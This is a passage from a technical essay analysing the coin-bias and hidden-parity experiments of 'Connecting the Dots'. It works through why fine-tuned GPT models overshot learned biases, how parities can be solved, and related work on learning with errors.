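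This is weak evidence about model size in general, because OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently, and Treutlein and colleagues could not check. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, a member of the team wrote that GPT-4 was more reliable than GPT-3.5 across the tasks, but that the team had too little information to draw firm conclusions about scale.

### Coins in later work

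Nobody appears to have published results for the coin task on a newer model, so it is unknown whether the models of 2026 would still answer 0.8 for both kinds of coin. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the hidden cities and hidden functions tasks, but not the coin task, on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights.

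Wang and colleagues' results suggest that anyone repeating the coin experiment would need to choose the fine-tuning method carefully. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. When they added matrices to every layer, the model scored close to zero on the test questions for both the functions and the cities. When they added them to only one layer, the model did well on the functions for a range of choices of layer and had some success with the cities. They suspect that training only one layer keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. A new model that failed on the coins might therefore do better with a different fine-tuning setup, and Treutlein and colleagues could not see how OpenAI's service had fine-tuned their models.

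The closest later experiment is in *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses 100 named coins with biases from 0.1 to 0.9. The models learn to write out a whole series of flips for a coin and are asked separately for its bias. *Self-CTRL* summarizes earlier work with a similar set-up as showing that models draw qualitative conclusions about the coins but struggle to state the exact bias, which is consistent with the results above.

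*Self-CTRL* then tries to train this weakness away by rewarding a model when its statement fits its behaviour. If the model states a bias *b* and its series contains *h* heads in *n* flips, the measure of fit is the log-likelihood

*h* ln *b* + (*n* − *h*) ln(1 − *b*)

This is highest when *b* equals the proportion of heads in the series. The model gets this training for 40 coins for which it had seen only flips before. For comparison, a second model learns from both flips and correctly stated biases for 90 coins, with the other ten held out.

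A single document in this experiment can contain many flips, so a model has less need to combine evidence across documents than in the original coin task. The models also practise stating biases, whereas Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know what a model would say without such practice. The reward measures agreement with the model's own flips instead of the true bias, so a model that produced 95% heads for a coin with a true bias of 0.8 would get the highest reward by stating 0.95.

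## Why did the models learn a stronger bias than the data contained?

The fine-tuned models' predictions of flips were more biased than the coins themselves. The learned bias was about 0.82 for coins with a true bias of 0.7, and about 0.97 for coins with a true bias of 0.8. Treutlein and colleagues write that they do not know why.

They measured the learned bias on the training prompts. For each model, they averaged the probabilities it gave to all answers with the same true probability, across the 15 code variants, so the figure for 0.8 combines heads for the coin that favours heads with tails for the coin that favours tails. A general preference for heads is therefore unlikely to explain the stronger bias, because it would raise the learned bias of one coin and lower that of the other. All the models tested in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* did have such a preference before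 they had seen any flips, some of them strongly.

The average of 0.5 for the fair coins is not evidence that the models had learned those coins were fair. Heads and tails both have a true probability of 0.5, so the average includes both, and a model that gave a fair coin 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails would also average 0.5.

The calculations below are not from *Connecting the Dots*. Their results are approximate because they start from 0.82 and 0.97, which are rounded averages over many models. The overshoot itself is clear, since every model trained on a bias of 0.8 learned one above 0.9.

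### The cost of overshooting

If a coin lands on its favoured side with probability *p* and the model predicts that side with probability *q*, the average training loss is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

Its slope is

d*L*/d*q* = −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above *p*, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true bias. The table gives the loss at three predictions for each kind of coin.

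| True bias | Loss at the true bias | Loss at the learned bias | Loss at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.65 (at 0.82) | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.73 (at 0.97) | 0.69 |

The models trained with a bias of 0.7 did worse than they could have, but better than a model that had learned nothing. Those trained with a bias of 0.8 would have had a lower loss on their biased coins if they had predicted a probability of 0.5 for each flip. Almost all of their loss comes from the one flip in five that went against the bias, because an outcome with a predicted probability of 0.03 adds 3.5 nats of loss.

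Rounding doesn't change this conclusion, because any prediction above about 0.964 is worse than 0.5 for these coins. Averaging doesn't change it either. The loss curve bends upwards, so models whose different predictions average 0.97 have a higher average loss than a single model that always predicts 0.97.

The paper's training score makes the problem look smaller. An error of 0.17 on half of the coins lowers the score by only 0.085, so models that were right about the fair coins would still have scored about 0.92 in the runs with a bias of 0.8. The logarithmic loss, which training was supposed to reduce, penalizes overconfidence much more heavily.

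Overfitting is not a good explanation either. A model that overfits does very well on its training data and badly on new data, but these models fitted their training data badly. Each training prompt came with the two answers in exactly the right proportions, so even a model that had memorised the whole training set would predict 0.8.

A weak training signal is also an unlikely explanation for the error. A language model computes a score for each possible token, and the difference between the scores of two answers is the logarithm of their odds. The slope of the loss with respect to these log-odds is *q* − *p*, the model's probability minus the true one. A model that starts at 0.5 on a 0.8 coin gets an average push of 0.3 towards the favoured side. At 0.97 it should get a push of 0.17 in the opposite direction, which is more than half as strong.

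### Is it one uniform sharpening?

Perhaps the models learned the right values and something then made all their predictions more extreme by the same factor. Sampling at a low temperature has this effect. The model's scores are divided by the temperature before it picks a token, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds between any two answers. If this explanation were right, the same factor should fit both kinds of coin.

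| True bias | Log-odds of the true bias | Log-odds of the learned bias | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.52 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 3.48 | 2.5 |

A single factor doesn't fit both results. Turning 0.8 into 0.92 takes a factor of 1.8, while turning 0.7 into 0.89 takes a factor of 2.5. The rounding of the averages is too small to explain the difference between the two factors.

However, an average of probabilities can hide large differences between models or prompts. Suppose half of the predictions for a 0.7 coin were 0.97 and the other half were 0.67. The average prediction would be 0.82, but the average log-odds would be 2.09, which is again about 2.5 times the correct value. So the data rule out a factor that is the same for every model and every prompt, but not one that varies around the same average for both kinds of coin. The log-odds of the individual predictions would show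 whether the factor varies in this way.

### An after-effect of human feedback

Treutlein and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI had already used RLHF on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before the researchers fine-tuned them on coin flips. They point out that RLHF causes "mode collapse", in which a model's probabilities no longer reflect the frequencies in its training data, and suggest that the same mechanism may explain the stronger bias.

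There is good evidence that this kind of training makes models worse at being random. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to be helpful and safe. The base models were consistently better at producing random numbers and at games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player should be unpredictable. The further-trained models favoured certain numbers, notably 7, and in some game positions their next move was almost perfectly predictable.

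The cause is probably how developers reward the models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as shifting probability within the distribution that the model learned from text. The reward usually depends on one answer at a time. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that no single coin flip is right or wrong. Only a large number of flips can show whether a model produces heads too often, so rewarding single answers doesn't train a model to keep its frequencies right.

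Yet such models do not always err toward overconfidence. Arabi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, and it gave heads a probability of 0.678. For other distributions, they used the correct answer to choose the best temperature for each target, but this removed only 19% of the error. If further training had only sharpened all the probabilities, a higher temperature would have removed much more. The wording of the request also matters. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found that one change of wording halved a Llama model's average error on coins with a stated bias.

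The RLHF explanation has a more basic problem. RLHF came before the coin training, when the names KLS and MPQ meant nothing to the model, and the coins changed roles between runs, so the probabilities RLHF left behind could not have favoured the correct side of each coin. The fine-tuning had to create the bias, and it overshot the true value. RLHF could still be responsible if it changed how a model responds to further training, for example by leaving it in a state where small changes to the weights cause large changes in log-odds. But that is a different claim from saying that models after RLHF are bad at randomness, and the studies above do not test it.

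### Unknown features of the fine-tuning service

The other suggestion is that OpenAI's service includes some undisclosed step that improves results for typical customers and has an unexpected effect on coins. Treutlein and colleagues could choose the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate, which they set to 1. They could not see the rest of the procedure.

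No exotic step is needed to produce an overshoot. Many training programs limit the size of each update, a technique called gradient clipping, so that one unusual batch cannot do much harm. For a coin that favours heads, each head pushes the log-odds up by an amount proportional to 1 − *q*, and each tail pushes them down by an amount proportional to *q*. With no limit, the pushes balance when

*p*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*, so *q* = *p*

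Now suppose that no single push can be larger than 0.4. The limit affects only the tails, because they are the surprising outcome and produce the larger pushes. The balance becomes

*p*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × 0.4

This gives a learned bias of 0.83 for a 0.7 coin and 0.90 for a 0.8 coin. The first value is close to the observed average, but the second is below the observed 0.97. A limit of 0.12 would give 0.97 for the 0.8 coin, but it would also give 0.95 for the 0.7 coin, which is too high, so no single limit matches both averages.

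This toy model has only one adjustable number per coin, and real training programs usually limit the update from a whole batch. It shows only that limiting updates, an ordinary safeguard, can push predictions past the true bias. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the service had a limit strict enough to have this effect.

A high learning rate is a less convincing explanation. It would make the predictions jump around, but in the same toy model without a limit, the upward and downward pushes cancel only if the average prediction equals the true bias. The overshoot appeared in the average over many models, so random jumps alone would not explain it.

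### Can sampled outcomes teach the right frequencies?

If RLHF made it impossible to learn frequencies from single outcomes, chat models should fail at this whatever software trains them. Baldelli and colleagues provide the closest test. They fine-tuned 12 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. All 12 had already gone through further training after learning to predict text. GPT-OSS is particularly relevant because it is an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, so they could fine-tune it without using OpenAI's service.

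One of their two methods trains a model on single random numbers, much like the coin training. The other trains it on the distribution itself, by comparing the model's probabilities for each next token of the number with the correct ones. For a coin, the target would be "80% H, 20% T" instead of one H or one T.

The training set had 1,988 prompts covering 24 kinds of distribution. Training on outcomes used 32 fresh draws per prompt and 1,988 updates. Training on the distribution carries more information per example, and the researchers first used only 189 updates for it. They then repeated it on four models with 2,016 updates to separate the effect of the method from that of longer training.

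The table shows results on 12 kinds of distribution that the models had not trained on, including a biased coin. The error is the average distance between the model's numbers and the target distribution, divided by the width of the target's middle 90% range.

| Model | Before training | Distribution, 189 updates | Distribution, 2,016 updates | Outcomes, 1,988 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
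| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With a similar number of updates, the differences between the two methods were within the statistical uncertainty for all four models. So single outcomes are not inherently worse for training than the full distribution, and chat models can learn from them.

The remaining errors are still sizable, though. For a moderately biased coin, this measure of error equals the difference between the model's probability and the true one, so an error of 0.12 would mean, for example, predicting 0.82 for a 0.7 coin. Most of the distributions in the test are harder than a coin, so the table doesn't show how well these models handle coins. On familiar kinds of distribution with new parameters, the four models trained on outcomes had errors between 0.05 and 0.09.

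A more important difference is that the prompts name the distribution. For example, a model might be asked to draw from a normal distribution with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 3. It may have learned what such numbers look like before this training, and the training may mainly teach it to use what it learned. The models' success on kinds of distribution that never occurred in training suggests this, because they cannot have learned those frequencies by counting. A model could be good at following a stated distribution and still misjudge a frequency that it has to learn from examples, like the bias of KLS.

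Arabi and colleagues trained their small Qwen model directly on stated probabilities with cross-entropy, the kind of loss used for the coins. As the mathematics predicts, the model fitted its training targets better than with any other method they tried. However, its score on a general knowledge test fell by 10 percentage points, and its score on following instructions fell by 23.

These studies suggest that chat models can learn frequencies through ordinary fine-tuning. This makes it somewhat more likely that the stronger bias came from something specific to OpenAI's service or its older models. The studies do not rule out a problem that occurs only when the bias is hidden.

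### What the overshoot does to the models' answers

The models trained on data with a 0.7 probability of heads preferred 80 heads to 70. That preference was wrong for the data but may have been consistent with the models' own predictions. If heads has a probability of 0.82, exactly 80 heads is about 70 times as likely as exactly 70 heads. At 0.97, it is more than 20 billion times as likely.

If a model had perfect access to its learned bias and divided its probability between the two options according to these ratios, it would give 80 heads a probability of 0.99 after training on 0.7 and almost exactly 1 after training on 0.8. The average score would be about 51%, because 80 is the correct answer for only half of the models. We would therefore expect a low score on this question from models that report their learned bias accurately. Models that favored 80 regardless of their training would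 get a similar score.

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the models were bad at stating the bias they had learned or had learned the wrong bias. They rescored the answers to the two questions about the size of the bias, using the learned values as the correct answers. This changed the targets from 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.03, 0.17, 0.5, 0.82 and 0.97.

The score on the multiple-choice question did not change. If the correct option was now the one closer to the learned bias, the score should have gone up, because 0.82 and 0.97 are both closer to 0.8 than to 0.7, and all the models preferred 0.8. Either the preference for 0.8 among the models trained on 0.7 was too slight to make a visible difference, or the researchers used some other method, such as offering 0.82 and 0.97 as the options. *Connecting the Dots* does not say which.

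GPT-3.5's score fell and GPT-4's rose on the free-form question, where the model writes the coin's probability of heads as code. An answer still had to be within 0.1 of the target. The next table shows how the change affects four possible answers about a coin that favours heads.

| Number written | True bias 0.7: correct before? | Correct after (target 0.82)? | True bias 0.8: correct before? | Correct after (target 0.97)? |
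|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.85 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | No | No | No | Yes |

Because the change tends to hurt moderate numbers and help extreme ones, the opposite movements suggest that GPT-4 wrote extreme numbers more often than GPT-3.5 did. If so, some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes on this question were accurate statements of a bias it had learned wrongly, which would help explain why it did no better than GPT-3.5.

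Treutlein and colleagues call the results inconclusive, which seems right because there were only eight GPT-4 models and the new targets were averages over all the models. A model that had learned a bias of 0.91 and answered 0.85 would count as wrong against a target of 0.97, even though its answer was close to the bias it had learned. A better test would compare each answer with the bias the same model had learned for the same coin.

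### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test the explanations on an open-weight model whose developer has released both the base and RLHF versions. They would train both on the original 6,000 coin documents, using software that lets them control every setting. The documents are short pieces of code, so a base model should be able to handle them without chat training.

Each version would be trained twice, once on single outcomes and once on the proportions themselves. Comparing these two runs would expose a problem like clipping. When a model trains on "80% H, 20% T", the pushes from heads and tails cancel within each example once the prediction reaches 0.8. A limit on update size can slow the model's approach to 0.8 but can't change the value at which the pushes cancel.

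| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the version after RLHF overshoots | RLHF changes how a model learns from outcomes |
| Both overshoot, but only when they train on single outcomes | The training procedure handles surprising outcomes badly |
| Both overshoot with either kind of training | Something about the task or the training settings |
| Neither overshoots | Something specific to OpenAI's service or models |

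If both versions overshot on single outcomes, the researchers could switch clipping off, change the learning rate and compare LoRA with training all the weights. If neither did, they could add features like these one at a time until the overshoot appeared. This could show that a feature is enough to cause the overshoot, but not that OpenAI used it.

Further experiments could include coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 and record the log-odds for each coin and each code variant throughout training. Uniform sharpening would multiply the log-odds of every coin by the same factor. These measurements would also show whether the predictions passed the true bias early and then levelled off or kept drifting away from it, and what the models had learned about each fair coin, which can't be determined from the published average.

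The experiment would take little compute. Baldelli and colleagues' runs on sampled outcomes each covered about 64,000 short examples and took a median of 18 minutes on four graphics processors. Four passes through the coin documents come to 24,000 examples. If one of the models learned a bias of exactly 0.8, its answers would also be easier to interpret than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the true and learned biases would be the same. A wrong answer about the coin could then only mean that the model had failed to state what it had learned.

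## How can hidden bits be recovered from parities, and how hard is it?

Each hidden bit in the parity task is either 0 or 1, so no error corresponds to learning 0.97 for a coin with a true bias of 0.8. The task is hard because few documents reveal a bit on their own, so the model must combine them.

### Parities as equations

A parity document is a linear equation modulo 2. Two copies of a bit cancel, so adding two equations that both contain A removes A.

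Suppose that four documents give these parities of four hidden bits, with all sums modulo 2:

```
(1)  A + B + C = 0
(2)  B + C + D = 1
(3)  A + C + D = 0
(4)  A + B + D = 1
```

No single equation determines any variable. Adding (1) and (3) gives B + D = 0. Adding that to (2) cancels B and D and leaves C = 1. Adding (1) and (4) gives C + D = 1, so D = 0. Since B + D = 0, B is also 0, and equation (1) then gives A = 1.

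This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving ordinary linear equations. It finds *n* hidden bits from *n* equations if no equation is a sum of others. The answer in any further document about the same variables follows from those equations.

A learner can also use the equations without solving them. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) point out in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if a new example is the sum of earlier examples, its answer is the sum of their answers. For instance, a learner could predict A + B + C + D by adding all four equations. Each variable occurs three times, so two copies cancel and one remains, and the answer is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 0. In principle, a system could therefore predict new parities perfectly without storing the value of A.

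### Flipping every bit

Suppose every document has an even number of terms, such as A + B = 1, B + C = 1 and C + D = 1. The values 1, 0, 1, 0 fit all three equations, but so do 0, 1, 0, 1. More documents of this kind could not rule out either solution, because flipping all the bits leaves every parity the same. Each flipped term adds 1 to the sum modulo 2, and an even number of 1s adds up to 0. Documents of even length can show which variables are equal, but not which of the two groups has the value 1.

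A document with an odd number of terms lets the learner tell the true bits from their opposites, because flipping all the bits changes its answer. One such document is enough if the learner already knows which variables are equal. In the task from *Connecting the Dots*, documents have four, five or six terms, so about a third have an odd number. Repeated names don't change this, because they cancel in pairs and leave an odd number of terms.

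Knowing how many bits are 1 would not distinguish the true assignment from the flipped one in this task, because both have four 1s among the eight variables.

A learner that used only the four-term and six-term documents could therefore correctly tell whether any two variables are equal and still get all eight values wrong. Over many training runs, it would get all eight right about half the time and all eight wrong otherwise, so its average accuracy on single values would be about 50%, the same as guessing.

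### Why parity has a reputation for being hard

Treutlein and colleagues describe parity learning as a widely studied hard problem. In the textbook version, the learner sees strings of *n* random bits, each labeled with the parity of the bits at certain secret positions. In the document task, each string corresponds to a list of which variables are in the sum. The secret positions correspond to the variables whose value is 1, because the others add nothing to the sum. With eight variables, the learner has to find four secret positions.

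Elimination solves the textbook version quickly even for large *n*. The problem becomes hard when something stops the learner from using elimination.

Noise is one such obstacle. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability η. Blum and colleagues show that the sum of *s* answers is then right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^*s*

If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the sum of two answers is right 62.5% of the time and the sum of eight only 50.2%. Elimination may have to add many equations to isolate one variable, so for large *n* its results would be little better than coin flips. A learner could instead try all 2^*n* assignments and keep the one that fits the answers best, but this takes too long when *n* is large.

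Blum and colleagues found a somewhat faster method. It collects many extra examples, divides the positions into blocks, and adds examples that agree on a whole block, which cancels that block in one step. After it has done this for all but one block, some of the remaining examples contain a single variable and are sums of relatively few originals. The method takes 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, which is still impractical for large *n*. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that noisy parity is hard.

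Memory is another obstacle. Elimination may have to store *n* equations of *n* bits each, or about *n*² bits. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that a learner with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with *n*. The proof applies to learners that see a stream of examples and cannot go back to one unless they have stored it. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) shows that learners that go through the examples any fixed number of times also need either memory that grows with *n*² or exponentially many examples. The GPT models in the parity task went through their 32,000 documents only once, so they could keep information from a document only in their weights.

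The obstacle most relevant to neural networks is that a partly correct solution to a parity problem predicts no better than random guessing. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that in the textbook version, any wrong guess about the secret positions has zero correlation with the labels. This is true even of a guess that has seven of eight bits right. It is a problem for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, because gradient descent makes many small changes that each reduce the average error.

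Theorists study this problem using learners that make statistical queries. Such a learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for averages over them, such as how often the first bit equals the label, and each answer has a small error. It needs on the order of *n*^*k* queries to find *k* secret positions among *n*, while a learner that can use the examples directly needs only about *k* log *n* examples. Gradients are also averages over examples, so gradient descent has roughly the same limitation.

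This limit is not very restrictive for small problems. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions. With suitable settings, every kind solved the task by gradient descent within 100,000 steps. Most showed no visible improvement for a long time, then their error fell quickly.

Barak and colleagues show that the gradient contains a weak signal about the correct positions from the start. Training gradually amplifies this signal, long before the error improves. If the networks had been searching at random until they got lucky, as it seemed, some runs should have finished very early, but none did.

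The statistical query results show that every algorithm has some parity it cannot learn efficiently, but they do not show that any particular parity is hard. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that every parity of enough bits is hard for a simple network with one hidden layer, trained by a noisy form of gradient descent. The number of training steps grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity. Their theorem assumes strings of at least 30 bits, so it does not cover a task with eight-bit strings.

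### How hard are eight bits?

None of the general obstacles is serious in Treutlein and colleagues' task. The answers contain no noise. When *n* is 8, Raz's threshold of *n*²/25 is less than three bits, fewer than the eight a learner needs just to store the assignment. A computer could also test all 256 possible assignments almost instantly.

The documents also give more help than textbook examples do, because names can repeat and cancel. The calculations below are not in *Connecting the Dots*, and they assume that the three lengths are equally common. A five-term document reduces to a single variable if exactly one name occurs an odd number of times. With eight names, this can happen in four ways:

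| Pattern | Example | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One name five times | A + A + A + A + A | 8 |
| One name three times, another twice | A + A + A + B + B | 560 |
| One name once, another four times | A + B + B + B + B | 280 |
| One name once, two others twice each | A + A + B + B + C | 5,040 |

The last number is the product of eight choices for the single name, 21 for the two pairs and 30 for the order. The total is 5,888 out of 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences, or 18%. Only five-term documents can reveal the value of a variable, so about 6% of all documents do. In a training set of 32,000, that is about 1,900 documents, or 240 for each variable.

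The next table shows how many names remain after cancelling, in rounded percentages.

| Names left | Four terms | Five terms | Six terms | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | – | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | – | 18% | – | 6% |
| 2 | 55% | – | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | – | 62% | – | 21% |
| 4 | 41% | – | 51% | 31% |
| 5 | – | 21% | – | 7% |
| 6 | – | – | 8% | 3% |

Nearly a third of the documents show only whether two variables are equal. One example printed in *Connecting the Dots* has six terms but only three different names, and four of the terms cancel, leaving two variables to compare.

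Short documents also give a learner some credit for a partly correct solution. Suppose a learner has *w* of the eight bits wrong. Each term in a document is one of the wrong bits with probability *w*/8, and the learner's prediction is correct if the document contains an even number of wrong terms. The noise formula from Blum and colleagues applies here with η = *w*/8, so for a document with *k* terms the probability of a correct prediction is ½ + ½(1 − *w*/4)^*k*. Averaged over the three lengths, this gives:

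| Wrong bits | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 51% |
| 7 | 54% |
| 8 | 67% |

In the textbook version, every row but the first would be 50%, whereas here a learner with one wrong bit does clearly better than chance. But a random guess will usually have three, four or five wrong bits, and in that range correcting one barely changes its accuracy. The last row shows the flipping problem again, since a learner with every bit wrong still predicts all the four-term and six-term documents correctly.

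The same percentages show how quickly the documents rule out wrong assignments. An assignment with one wrong bit fits a document with probability 0.62, so it fits 20 documents in a row with probability 0.62²⁰, or less than 0.01%. Adding up the corresponding probabilities for all 255 wrong assignments gives about 0.1%, so 20 documents almost always determine all eight bits, and the GPT models trained on 1,600 times as many.

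So the data contain far more information than necessary, and an ordinary program could extract it easily. A language model has to extract it through small updates to its weights. Its task is in one respect harder than that of Barak and colleagues' networks, because they received each bit at a fixed position, while the language model has to recognise a five-letter name, split into three tokens, wherever it occurs in the code. But it also has an advantage, because it can already interpret Python and has probably been trained on many descriptions of parity.

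### A toy learner

A very simple learner can illustrate how the shortest documents might start the process. This illustration is not a finding about language models, which need not store anything like a separate belief about each bit.

The toy learner gives the correct value of each bit a probability *p* and treats the bits as independent. It cancels repeated names before making a prediction. If two names are left, its parity is correct when it has both bits right or both wrong:

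*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = ½ + ½(2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

Each further name adds another factor, so for *r* names the probability of a correct parity is

*P* = ½ + ½(2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1) … (2*p*ᵣ − 1)

This is the noise formula once more, with uncertainty about the bits in place of errors in the answers.

Suppose the learner starts with *p* = 0.5 for every bit, which makes all the factors 0, and reduces the loss −ln *P* in small steps. If a document has two or more names left, changing one belief leaves at least one other factor at 0, so *P* stays at 0.5 and the loss does not change. If only one name is left, *P* equals *p*, and raising *p* reduces the loss immediately. The learner can therefore learn only from single-variable documents at first.

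Longer documents become useful once the beliefs have moved. The table shows how strongly a document pushes one belief towards the correct value when all the beliefs are equal. (The push is the rate at which the loss falls as 2*p* − 1 rises.)

| Names left | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

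A given variable is about ten times as likely to be in a two-name document as in a single-name one. As a result, the two-name documents together contribute more than the single-name documents once *p* exceeds about 0.54. At *p* = 0.9, even documents with four names contribute a lot.

Starting at exactly 0.5 is a special case. If the initial beliefs were slightly uneven, two-name documents would have an effect from the start, but they would push each belief in whatever direction the others already leaned. They could lead the learner to the completely flipped assignment as easily as to the correct one, whereas single-name documents always push towards the truth.

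Experiments with small transformers also suggest that short examples help. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to compute the parity of a visible string. Accuracy on 32-bit strings stayed at 50% when every training string had 32 bits, but reached 100% when the lengths varied from 1 to 32. They also trained a model to add up to 64 numbers modulo 257 and found that it learned sums with one non-zero number before sums with more. These models had no hidden values to infer, so the experiments show only that short examples make modular sums easier to learn.

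*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies parities with secret positions. In the paper's simplified setting, gradient descent can find the positions from strings in which few of the bits count towards the parity, and finds them faster if it sees those strings first. If such strings are rare and occur in random order, the other examples drown out their signal. The parity documents for GPT were not sorted by difficulty, but the easy ones were not rare.

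Researchers could test whether language models depend on single-variable documents by training one on documents that never repeat a name. Elimination would still recover every bit, but the toy learner's estimates would stay at 0.5. If the language model succeeded, it would have to be learning differently from the toy learner.

### Reading out a secret by querying

In cryptography, researchers have recovered secrets from transformers that cannot answer questions in words. They train a model on sums that involve a secret, then work out the secret from its predictions for carefully chosen inputs. The underlying problem, learning with errors, resembles noisy parity with a larger modulus. Each example consists of a list *a* of *n* random numbers and the result

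*b* = *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ + *e* (mod *q*)

Here *s* is the secret and *e* is a small random error. Several new encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on this problem being hard.

In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict *b* from *a*, using secrets made up of 0s and a few 1s. They read out the secret's bits in two ways. In the first, they entered a list of zeros with one large number *K* in position *i*. The correct *b* is then close to 0 if the secret's bit in that position is 0, and close to *K* if it is 1. In the second, they changed one number in an ordinary list. If the prediction hardly changed, the secret's bit in that position was probably 0. They could check a complete guess against the original examples, because the correct secret leaves only small errors.

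The models didn't have to be accurate for this to work. Wenger and colleagues began using the second method when 30% of a model's predictions were within a tenth of *q* of the correct result, compared with 20% by chance. They recovered secrets with three 1s among up to 128 positions. Even with 128 positions, there are only 341,376 such secrets, so an ordinary search would also have found them.

A later version, *SALSA VERDE* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2023), dropped the lists with a single non-zero number because they were too unlike the training data for the models to handle reliably. Instead, it used lists that resembled the training data and changed one number at a time. *NoMod* (2025) describes an intermediate version that also read bits from the model's attention maps, which record how strongly the model connects different parts of its input. Li, Wenger and colleagues found that comparing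 predictions worked better.

They also attacked secrets that contain both 1 and −1. To find out whether two non-zero entries of the secret were equal, they swapped the corresponding numbers in the list and checked whether the prediction changed. This sorted the entries into two groups without showing which group was 1, an ambiguity much like the one in the parity task, so they tested both possibilities against the data.

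The number of 1s in the secret still limits these attacks. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) recovered secrets with 75 non-zero entries among 512 positions, but only after computationally intensive preprocessing that made most of the numbers in the lists smaller. Without this preprocessing, on lists of 64 numbers, a million examples were enough to recover secrets with three 1s. Secrets with six 1s took at least 20 million examples, and the models had to see them several times. Repeating examples helped considerably. Models recovered some secrets after ten or twenty passes through a set of examples when one pass through the same set was not enough.

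In the parity task, a researcher could similarly test whether a model has learned WQQKG by asking for the parity of WQQKG + UHYCS + UHYCS + RDLLW + RDLLW. This has the same form as a training document, and the correct answer is the value of WQQKG. Asking "What is the value of WQQKG?" is a different test, because the model also has to connect what it learned from predicting parities with a question in words. If it answers the first question correctly and the second incorrectly, it has learned the value in a form it can use for parities but cannot state.

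## What did the fine-tuned models say about the hidden variables?

When Treutlein and colleagues asked fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models for the value of a hidden variable, the models gave the correct value an average probability of 80%. GPT-4 did better. *Connecting the Dots* shows the fine-tuned models' other scores on the parity task only as bars in a chart, without printed values, so most of the results below are in words.

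### Training on the sums

Each run had eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0, each named with five random capital letters. The researchers generated 32,000 documents per run and wrote the sums in varied Python syntax. Some programs add the variables and take the remainder after division by 2. Others use the `^` operator, which gives the parity of two bits. The first parity document quoted above originally used this operator inside a small function.

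Every prompt, including the test prompts, began with the same instruction. It told the model that it was a "superintelligent python interpreter" and that it should return the exact output of any code and answer ordinary questions normally.

Treutlein and colleagues trained ten GPT-3.5 models and five GPT-4 models, each with new names and newly generated documents. They trained each model on its documents once, in batches of 64, for a total of 500 updates. The coin models had received 6,000 updates, but with a learning-rate multiplier of 1, compared with 10 here.

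*Connecting the Dots* also used LoRA to fine-tune ten copies each of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which have about 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each copy received 6,000 updates on batches of 64, or 384,000 examples, twelve times as many as each GPT model. The paper does not state whether these examples were all new or came from repeated passes through a smaller set.

### The tests

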